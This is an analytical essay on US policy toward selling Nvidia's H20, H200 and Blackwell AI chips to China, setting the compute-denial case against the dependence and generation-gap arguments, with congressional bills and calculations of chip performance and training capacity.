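The claim about computing power rests on scaling laws, which hold that a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary that favours looser controls, cites the historian Chris Miller's view that the Biden administration imposed the 2022 controls mainly because its National Security Council had come to believe that AI would advance only as fast as the best chips allowed. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent.

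Those shares help explain why even a fairly small sale worries supporters of denial. Suppose China bought new chips equal to a tenth of the present world total. The United States would own as much computing power as before, but its advantage would fall from seven to one to three and a half to one. If China's computing power tripled every year, it would need about 21 months to grow from a tenth of today's world total to seven tenths, the current American share, but only about 14 months if it started from a fifth. The purchase would therefore shorten the American lead by about seven months. That figure depends on the growth rate, for which tripling is only an example, and national totals are a crude guide to how much computing power one developer can devote to a single model.

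The argument would fail if China could make the chips itself. Eight senators protesting the H200 decision pointed out in *Reed and Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales* that DeepSeek had just named its lack of American-designed chips as the biggest obstacle to competing with American companies. But Brookings reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu used only Chinese chips for its GLM-5 model, which writes code about as well as Anthropic's tools. This suggests Chinese chips are good enough to build a strong model, but it doesn't show whether China has enough of them to build many such models and run them for hundreds of millions of people.

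A sale also shortens the lead only if it adds to the chips China would otherwise have. Trump's officials hoped that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, depriving it of the money and experience it needs to improve. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Beijing had already signalled it would make companies keep using Huawei's products and use foreign chips to meet the demand that Chinese firms could not. In that case, Huawei would still sell everything it can make, and China would get the H200s as well.

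Sullivan writes in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top national priority, and spent heavily on it with public money, before Washington considered the controls. He is responding to critics who say the controls backfired by driving China to build that industry. If he is right, lifting the controls won't persuade China's leaders to stop building it.

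### Whether the case depends on superintelligence

Supporters of denial differ in how much weight they give superintelligence. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written for Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or plans to imitate it later. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the right policy differs among them.

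Four of these worlds contain superintelligence, in which "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". Sullivan and Feldman's advice for those four is roughly this:

| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Catching up is hard** | Tighten chip controls as far as Washington can enforce them | Guard models, computing power and key people; use the lead to slow down for safety |
| **Catching up is easy** | Use controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own, which would make them useless | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, and spread American systems abroad before China does |

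They call for the toughest controls in only one of the four cases. If AI levels off, they think the stakes are lower and Washington should focus more on putting AI to use than on investing huge sums to reach the frontier first.

A February 2026 Brookings commentary uses this reasoning against Sullivan. It argues that progress has levelled off, so the best justification for strict controls has gone and Trump was probably right to relax them. The commentary also praises recent improvements in AI coding tools, so its claim of a plateau is about whether ever larger models will lead to superintelligence, and AI could still improve in other ways.

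Even someone who thinks AI progress may plateau might hesitate to sell, because Washington has to choose before it knows whether it will. Nvidia cannot take back the H200s it has shipped, while BIS could lift a ban in weeks. If superintelligence has a one in five chance of arriving soon, and losing the lead would then be disastrous, that risk can outweigh several years of export earnings. Opponents can answer that a lost market may be as hard to recover as a lost lead. But Sullivan and Feldman note that loosening the controls makes it easier for rivals to catch up, so an official who sells chips because China will catch up anyway makes that outcome more likely.

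Sullivan's own case doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *The Tech High Ground* he describes a contest with "no end date" and no final winner. He argues that more computing power would speed up nearly every field of science and military technology, and that relaxing the controls would voluntarily give up one of America's most decisive advantages. He would restrict only a few sensitive technologies, but tightly, a policy he calls "small yard, high fence". On this account, a lead in computing power is worth less if AI improves slowly, but it is still worth having.

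### The objections to the H20 and to the H200

The H200 does arithmetic six to seven times as fast as the H20 but moves data from memory only about a fifth faster, so the H20 comes much closer to the H200 at running models than at training them. Critics of the two decisions therefore had to make somewhat different arguments.

Opponents of selling the H20 had to show that it was dangerous to let China run more AI. Amodei took this view in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, before the government made any of its decisions about the chip. He acknowledged that the H20 was less efficient for training but wrote that the United States should ban it anyway. After the administration reversed itself that July, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was far better than anything China could make and would substantially boost China's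 AI development.

A country's AI power depends on how many chips it has as well as on the quality of its best model. If two countries have identical models but one has twice the chips, that country can run twice as many AI agents to write software, do research or break into computers. Chips that are good at running models also help improve them through reinforcement learning. These uses were a better reason for the April restriction than the government's stated concern about supercomputers.

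Critics could also object that the H200 would let China train stronger models. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told the New York Times, adding that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". The eight senators said Trump was about to remove the barrier that DeepSeek had complained of. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His comparison differs sharply from the Strategy, which seeks to keep chips from small pariah states of North Korea's kind but puts China in a different category.

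Amodei also has a commercial interest in denying China chips. According to *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* (Albergotti, 2025), executives at leading American AI companies said they expected H200s to bring them new competition from Chinese firms such as Alibaba. Anthropic would presumably face that competition too. Amodei's argument may still be right, but he is no more disinterested than Huang, who sells the chips and argues the opposite.

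Some critics of the decision did not share the reasoning behind denial. Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, criticized the administration for lacking a coherent policy, calling its approach "haphazard and transactional" in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025). But he also said that the competition would come down to whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation around the world, and noted that Nvidia agreed. One could conclude from this that Nvidia should sell more chips in China.

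### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to pass restrictions through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The proposals that got furthest were milder than the speeches in their favour.

The GAIN AI Act, by the Indiana Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. In a July 2026 statement, published by the local radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, Banks claimed that the act's core principles had survived in the H200 rule that BIS issued that January. The rule partly supports him. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters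 must certify that their sales will not delay American orders, and the chips they send may not exceed half the total processing performance of those shipped to American customers. But a rule that puts American buyers first denies China chips only while there is a shortage.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast said that Huang could sell the chips to anyone he liked if they were only for video games, but that they would shape the future of war. The bill would require exporters to get a licence for chips above a certain power, and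 Congress could block the licence by joint resolution. Exports of chips above a higher limit to China and other countries of concern would be illegal. The bill would also cancel existing licences and suspend sales until the administration submitted a national security strategy for AI exports, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*.

Congress would find the power to block licences hard to use, because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The power's main effect would probably be to make a president defend his licences in public. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a simpler bill in December 2025 that would have banned H200 sales outright. The committee had not taken up that bill when it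 approved Mast's.

Banks then added his own version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. The Commerce Department could still license weaker chips after certifying to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing limits on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Banks accurately presented this as support for "President Trump's policy", since the bill would write into law the line Trump drew between Hopper and Blackwell chips, which allows sales of the H200.

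A scandal at Nvidia finally moved the party leaders. In November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and whose former company already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he resigned on November 12 and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it. On December 1 he conceded under oath that buyers had diverted some Nvidia chips to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The episode is evidence about smuggling and Nvidia's influence in Washington, but it has little bearing on whether a lead in AI would be decisive or whether BIS should license a sale to a known Chinese company.

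On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed from lawmakers to enter the final defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Besides the AI OVERWATCH Act, the package would contain the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to be trackable abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act matters to the argument for denial because withholding Nvidia's chips achieves less if China can buy the equipment to make its own. The Chip Security Act is much closer to the Strategy's compute security, and someone who did not want to hold China back could vote for it.

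Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act's final form differ. Lau and colleagues, writing on December 1, describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Eastland, writing a few days later, describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The difference is large for a policy of keeping China behind, because a future administration could allow Blackwell sales once a temporary ban expired, as Trump allowed H200 sales when Nvidia had a better chip.

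### Whether a lead is safer than parity

Supporters of compute denial want the United States to stay ahead of China for as long as it can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to resist any lead that threatens its survival. The two positions draw opposite lessons from the same belief, that reaching superintelligence first could be decisive. If Beijing shares that belief, it has a strong reason to sabotage the American projects that might get there.

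Sullivan and Feldman would protect data centers against sabotage if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy and China is racing to build it. In that case, they say, Washington might also have to consider a new Manhattan Project. The Strategy argues that such protection would fail and that such a project would provoke the sabotage. Sullivan and Feldman give no detailed reason to think the defences would hold.

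They would probably answer that a lead is still safer than parity. When two countries are level, neither can easily slow down, because the one that stops to test its AI may fall behind. Sullivan and Feldman write that a United States without a close rival could more comfortably restrain itself while safety work caught up. An agreement between two racing powers to hold back would be fragile, because each would distrust the other, struggle to verify its compliance and stand to gain by cheating. Amodei added a military reason in a January 2025 essay. He argued that if China could not obtain millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time, and they might use that time to gain a lasting advantage. If both sides had such AI, China could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and perhaps pull ahead.

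This answer works best when the lead is large. Sullivan and Feldman expect comfortable restraint in a world where China isn't racing, but they think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A rival that is one year behind may be more dangerous than one that is level or five years behind, because it can see what it is about to lose and still has the means to try to prevent it. The H200 decision affects a lead of about this size, and a few months either way could leave China close enough to feel threatened but too far behind to catch up.

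A government could combine denial with deterrence by refusing to sell China chips while negotiating over the most dangerous projects. Sullivan wants something similar. In *The Tech High Ground*, he calls for "a floor of stability" between the two countries and for cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom. But such a bargain would ask Beijing to accept second place indefinitely, and Beijing's main leverage for better terms would be the threat to sabotage the United States.

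## The case for selling China older chips

The officials who approved the chip sales also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they thought it could do so while selling China some chips. They gave two main reasons, often together. The first was that if Chinese companies come to depend on American chips for their AI, Huawei loses customers and Washington gains leverage over China. The second was that older chips are safe to sell as long as the best ones stay in the United States. The Brookings commentary of February 2026 added that strict controls have little point if superintelligence is a long way off. All three arguments favour licensing the H200, but they rest on different views of how dangerous advanced AI is and lead to different conclusions about whether China should get Blackwell chips too.

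### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Lutnick put the dependence argument most bluntly on July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming. He told CNBC that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could make and keep China buying American chips. He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported.

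The stack is the chip plus the software for programming it. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code and learn less mature tools. The longer a team stays with Nvidia, the harder it is to switch. Meanwhile, Huawei lacks the outside programmers who would find faults in its software and write tools for it.

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said on CNBC the same day that it was important for the United States to compete with Huawei and take its market share (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Huang had argued this for years, and Nvidia had the most to gain. On an earnings call in 2025, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He worried that if Huawei had the whole Chinese market to itself, it would grow large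 enough to compete with Nvidia everywhere else. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

Kessler defended the January 2026 rule by saying that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which seems to be a milder form of the same argument. He did not mention Huawei or leverage, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release contained no estimate of how many Chinese developers would otherwise switch.

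Beijing can keep Nvidia from taking much business from Huawei by making companies buy Huawei's chips first, as the Carnegie Endowment's analysis implied. Amodei made a similar objection in January 2026. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, because they were determined to develop their own industry in any case. He thought this would take them many years and that American chips would give them a big boost in the meantime.

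Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products. It is hard to see why Beijing would limit those sales if they did Huawei no harm, so Chinese officials apparently take the dependence argument seriously. But their ability to limit imports also weakens the argument, because within whatever export limit Washington sets, they can admit the chips China needs and refuse those that would take sales from Huawei. Chinese officials reportedly found Lutnick's televised explanation of the plan insulting, and TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected* links his remarks to tighter Chinese limits on the H20.

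The case for the sales is stronger if they are combined with controls on the machines that make chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that those controls were crucial to keeping America's technological lead. The combination is coherent, but the controls on machines would hold Huawei back more than the chip sales would. If Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia's sales take few customers from it for now. They might still hurt Huawei later, when it has the factories but a generation of Chinese programmers has grown used to Nvidia's CUDA software.

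Dependence is also supposed to give Washington leverage. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the approach to a drug dealer's, in which Nvidia hooks China "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". That power is weaker than the comparison suggests because, unlike a drug, an AI chip lasts for years. Cutting off supplies would slow the growth of China's computing capacity without shutting down the data centers it already had. Using the leverage also weakens it, because each use gives Chinese buyers a reason to put up with Huawei's worse software. Since the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 almost without warning, any Chinese company planning a data center has had to allow for another halt.

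The dependence argument barely relies on the idea that superintelligence is a security threat. It is based on a view of AI as an industry in which whoever supplies the most customers gains influence over many years. If superintelligence arrived in three years, it would matter little whose software Chinese programmers preferred in ten. Leverage would then be useful only if Washington could stop a dangerous project by cutting off supplies long before the project had the chips it needed.

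Huang accepts that national security should limit what Nvidia sells. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and that complying with export rules was essential to national security (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). He was discussing how China might obtain restricted chips, and he did not concede that China would be dangerous with the chips it bought legally. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, had opened the hearing by describing a race to control machine intelligence that was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). To someone who shares Scott's view, winning customers in China is a poor reason to sell there.

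### Withholding the best chips

In the same CNBC interview, Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Sacks called it "deprecated", an engineering term for something that still works but is no longer recommended, and said the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips. On this argument, a sale is safe because American companies have better chips, regardless of what the chip being sold can do.

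The gap between the best US chips and those China could buy narrowed within five months. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, so the US went from selling China its fourth-best chip to withholding only the newest generations.

In November 2026, Trump told Fox News that the chips he had allowed China to buy were "semi-obsolete" and suggested he would approve Blackwell as well in two or three years, "because they'll have something else", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. American customers were already buying Blackwell chips in late 2025, so China would get them at least three years after that. If Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2026, its 18-month ban could expire in mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump had mentioned. His term ends in January 2029, so a three-year wait would leave the decision to his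 successor. In early December, he said that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not have them, as EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported.

This amounts to a rolling release, in which each new American chip frees an older one for export. It fits Kessler's remark that controls should evolve, but the limits in the January rule do not rise automatically. The rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Blackwell chips exceed those limits and still face a presumption of denial, so BIS would have to raise the limits or make an exception to allow their export.

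Keeping China one chip generation behind makes computing power more expensive for it without limiting how much it can have, because a buyer can make up the difference with more chips. If the newest chip does three times as much arithmetic as an older one, a company with 30,000 older chips has as much raw computing power as a rival with 10,000 new ones. The company with older chips needs more electricity, floor space and cabling, and it loses some speed because more chips have to exchange results. China may be better placed than most countries to handle these drawbacks, since it has an edge in energy, as Hendrycks said in his 2025 interview.

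Defenders of the sales can answer that American companies can also buy more chips, and are buying the newest ones in large numbers. That is a good answer as long as China's purchases are limited. The January rule caps them at half of what American customers receive. The policy's safety depends at least as much on this cap as on the gap between Hopper and Blackwell, although Trump and Lutnick talked mostly about the gap.

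Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, objected to the H20 sales in July 2025. Slotkin (2025) wrote that "every chip we send to China narrows the technology gap" between the two militaries, and compared the sales to President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. She was right that selling enough chips can narrow a gap in total strength, even if each chip is worse than its American equivalent. But the nuclear comparison is too strong for a chip that also has commercial uses, such as running a shopping assistant.

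The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, proposed a different rule in a letter of August 25, 2025. It would measure exports against China's best chip instead of America's. American companies could sell chips at most slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and China's total computing power could not exceed a tenth of America's. The committee hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware while limiting their most advanced AI.

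The committee's rule fits the dependence argument better than Lutnick's fourth-best standard does, because an American chip has to be better than Huawei's to attract Chinese customers, however it compares with Blackwell. But a chip that is only slightly better might not attract many customers, since their government wants them to buy from Huawei. Colin Kahl also estimated in January 2026 that China had about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. If so, the committee's cap would probably have left no room for sales.

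Officials also can't learn much from a chip's generation about dangers that depend on an absolute amount of computing power. If a country has enough computing power to train a model that can break into power grids, it can train one whether or not American companies have something better. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a chip can become more useful to its buyer even as newer Nvidia chips make it "semi-obsolete" in the market.

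The generation-gap argument accepts part of the premise about superintelligence. Holding back Blackwell implies that officials see a security threat in advanced AI, unless they only want to favour American buyers or keep something to bargain with. But they treat the threat as one they can manage year by year by staying ahead of China. That is reasonable if AI improves steadily and each year's lead is worth about as much as the last, but much less so if there is a point beyond which one country can dominate the others. The number of chips China has at that point would then matter more than their age.

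### If superintelligence is far off

A Brookings commentary considers the purpose of the controls and weighs the advantage they preserve against the damage they do to other American interests, such as dominance of the world chip market. It cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on earlier export controls that backfired.

The argument is that if superintelligence had been close, and only the best American chips could produce it, delaying China by a few years would have let American companies get there first and gain a permanent advantage. That hope led to the tighter controls of 2023 and the AI Diffusion rule. If progress has levelled off, as Brookings holds, a few years' delay no longer gives American companies a permanent advantage. Under the controls, they still lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to increasingly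 capable Chinese chips. The commentary adds that the controls work poorly, since DeepSeek and Alibaba produced strong models despite them.

The whole argument depends on whether progress has in fact stalled. If it has, the case for the strictest possible controls is weaker, because superintelligence is not close enough to justify their downsides. But there are still other reasons to restrict sales. Slotkin's objection was about the Chinese military, which could use better AI for intelligence or cyberattacks long before anyone built superintelligence. Sullivan expects computing power to matter in a competition that has no end point.

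Brookings also cites analysts who think that large models have become commodities, which customers choose by price and ease of use, and takes this as a sign that superintelligence is not coming soon. But if customers choose by price, the cost of running a model and the supply of chips to run it on matter a great deal. More H200s would help Alibaba serve customers abroad who might otherwise pay an American company. Brookings reports that Zhipu's model already has a dramatic price advantage over comparable American ones. A supporter of the sales could say that Nvidia would gain more than American AI companies would lose, and that customers everywhere benefit from cheaper AI. That may be true, but the commentary does not compare Nvidia's gain with those companies' losses.

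Only the generation-gap argument supports Trump's policy of approving the H200 but not Blackwell. If superintelligence is too distant to justify withholding the H200, as the long-timelines argument holds, it is hard to see why the United States should withhold Blackwell. The dependence argument also favors selling Blackwell, since a better chip retains more customers, and Nvidia under Huang did press for permission to sell it.

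Brookings nevertheless takes the threat more seriously than Huang or Lutnick did when they argued for keeping China dependent on American technology. It concedes that a blockade of the best chips "might have made sense" if superintelligence had been right around the corner. Brookings and Sullivan largely agree that imminent superintelligence could justify a blockade, but they disagree about how likely it is to be imminent. Someone who supported the sales on these grounds in February 2026 should therefore oppose them if AI starts to advance quickly, and would have to notice the change in time to stop them.

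### The sales and America's AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licences, the White House published its main statement of AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House wanted to build a lasting alliance around American technology while "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". It also told the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and others to collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects that might affect national security (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). So the administration regarded other countries' AI as a security matter, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

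The plan's language on chips was close to that of compute denial. Defense One (2025) quoted a passage on "Denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power. The scope of that denial is open to interpretation, and two law firms summarised it differently. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described the aim as keeping "the most advanced chips" from adversaries and countries of concern. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described it more broadly, as denying China and other adversaries AI computing power developed in the United States.

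The H20 sales fit the narrower reading, because the H20 was a slowed-down chip, but they clearly conflict with the broader one. The H200 is harder to reconcile with either. It is among the advanced chips that BIS restricts for China, and it falls short of "the most advanced" only if that phrase means Nvidia's newest generation. The administration could say it had meant this all along, which is again the generation-gap argument.

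The plan applies a version of the dependence argument to allies and partners. Arnold & Porter explained that the government would promote American AI packages to these countries largely to keep them from depending on China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) saw this as a marked change from the Biden administration's focus on restriction. Fenwick later described the January 2026 rule as following from the plan, which it said sought to balance security against the commercial benefits of spreading American chips around the world. The plan does seek that balance, but its heading for exports is "Export American AI to Allies and Partners", whereas Lutnick used the dependence argument to justify selling to China.

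Lutnick had seemed to think otherwise at his confirmation hearing, where he said that the United States had to stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) reminded him of this in a letter of July 18. The two positions would be consistent if dependence on American tools made a customer less of a competitor, but a Chinese company can depend on Nvidia and still use its chips to compete with American AI companies.

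The passage on tracking chips is also based on the assumption that they should not be in China. The plan directs the Commerce Department and two White House offices to explore location-verification features on advanced chips "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025). Such a feature could expose smuggled chips but would be of little use for H200s that BIS had licensed for China.

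The plan did not restrict remote access. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a commentary from interconnect, found nothing in it to stop a company in Malaysia from legally installing a large cluster of Blackwell chips and renting it to customers the US government might object to. The January rule requires a cloud company that wants licensed H200s to screen its customers. It also requires the exporter to disclose which intended remote users are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or belong to companies based there. These conditions cover older chips bound for China and would not apply to the Blackwell cluster in Malaysia.

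## How much computing power the licensed chips could provide

The H200 outperforms the H20 mostly in arithmetic speed, so the December decision went much further than August's for Chinese companies that want to train models, but only a little further for those that want to run them. The number of chips also matters, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote in December 2025 that the main question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. The January 2026 rule appears to allow about 900,000. Based on the latest production estimates, selling that many would cut Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power produced in 2026 from about 26:1 to about 12:1.

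### Scoring the chips

Most AI chips can work with numbers of several bit lengths, so BIS calculates total processing performance (TPP) for each length and uses the highest result. The H200 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 at either length. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2,368.

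These calculations are easy to get wrong because Nvidia's table for the H200 lists speeds that the chip reaches only when half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so that it can skip them. Those speeds are twice as high as the speeds without this shortcut. Lenovo Press lists both side by side in its description of H200 servers. The export rules count the speed without the shortcut. Otherwise the H200 would score about 31,700 and exceed the 21,000 limit that BIS set to admit it. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) claimed that it was 13 times as fast because it divided the H200's speed with the shortcut by the H20's speed without it.

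| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, licensed in August 2025 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025 | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200, approved in December 2025 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell), withheld | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |

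The speeds of the 950DT and the B300 come from the research institute Epoch AI. The H20's speed comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. The 910C's score follows from the same study's comparison with the H200.

Both Huawei chips are faster at arithmetic than the H20 and slower than the H200. When Moolenaar wrote in July 2025 that the H20 was far better than anything China could make, he was right about its memory bandwidth and probably its software, but the 910C was about five times as fast at arithmetic. The H200, which the United States offered in December, beat Huawei's chips on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Huawei's TPP scores also overstate its chips' performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire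 reported that DeepSeek's researchers had found the 910C to perform only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The TPP scores would suggest about 76 percent.

TPP exaggerates the gap between the H200 and Blackwell. The B300 scores 3.4 times as high, but that score reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot work with. Shorter numbers are faster to multiply but less precise, and at the end of 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading developer that trained large models using Blackwell's full 4-bit speed. On 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The B300 also costs more, so the institute estimated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending about 50 percent more and using H200s.

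Nvidia advertises a much larger gap for running models, claiming that its Blackwell systems are 30 times as fast as the H200. The Institute for Progress attributed a factor of 2 to comparing 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 to linking the Blackwell chips in much larger groups, and 2.5 to the higher price of a Blackwell chip. Removing all three reduced Blackwell's advantage to about 1.7 times. The adjustment for linking is the most doubtful, because Nvidia now sells H200s in linked groups of only eight and a Chinese buyer would have to find a way around that limit. Otherwise, the institute's industry contacts expected the H200 to be 2.5 to 5 times as expensive to use as Blackwell for a typical large commercial model.

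These comparisons suggest that Trump's description of the chips as "semi-obsolete" would have been inaccurate, at least when he approved them. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. Developers had typically trained leading models on each generation of chips for about four years, and Nvidia released the H200 in 2024. The description was more accurate by the time Trump used it in November 2026, because American companies had spent the year installing Blackwell chips.

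### Why the H20 runs models well and trains them poorly

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle about 97 percent of the time. The H200 does the arithmetic much faster but still needs 14.6 milliseconds to fetch the parameters. For a single user, the H20 therefore produces about 57 tokens a second and the H200 about 69.

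Companies usually run a model for several users at once. After a chip fetches the parameters, it can apply them to a whole batch of users before fetching them again, so each extra user adds only some arithmetic. In this example, an H20 can serve about 37 users, and an H200 about 206, before the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. The H200's advantage therefore grows with the size of the batch, up to the full factor of 6.7. In practice, batches are often small because requests arrive unpredictably, users want quick answers, and each conversation needs its own memory.

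Training is different because the developer has all the text in advance. A chip can process a very large batch each time it fetches the parameters, so the time spent fetching hardly matters. Training speed then depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, and an H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H200 to do the same calculations. A company would need about 67,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H200s.

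The same distinction applies to the stages of running a model. Before a model answers, it processes the user's question and any accompanying documents, and it can process all of that text at once, as in training. The H20 is slow at this stage, so it does better at writing a long answer to a short question than at summarising a long file. By contrast, according to Epoch AI, Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, another version of its newest chip, for this first stage and gave it slower memory, which the company can obtain more easily.

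### What a buyer could train

The following calculation is the author's own arithmetic, not a published estimate. An H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for one another, so assume that a developer gets 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. One H200 would then perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and larger numbers of chips would give these totals:

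| H200s | Operations in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Somewhat more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 225,000 | 6.9 × 10^26 | Somewhat more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
| 600,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 | Between three and four times the estimate for Grok 4 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. About 1 percent of the H200s that the January rule seems to permit could repeat the computing behind GPT-4 in three months. The middle row shows what each of four large Chinese companies would have if they divided 900,000 chips equally. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could perform about twice as many operations in the same time.

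The bottom row is much harder to achieve than the multiplication suggests, because all 600,000 chips would have to work as one linked cluster. McGuire estimates that the largest data center in operation in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. A Chinese company would need to build a cluster more than twice that size and then use all of it for one model. Developers don't usually devote all their computing power to a single model. The Carnegie Endowment noted that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research and the rest to train and run its public models.

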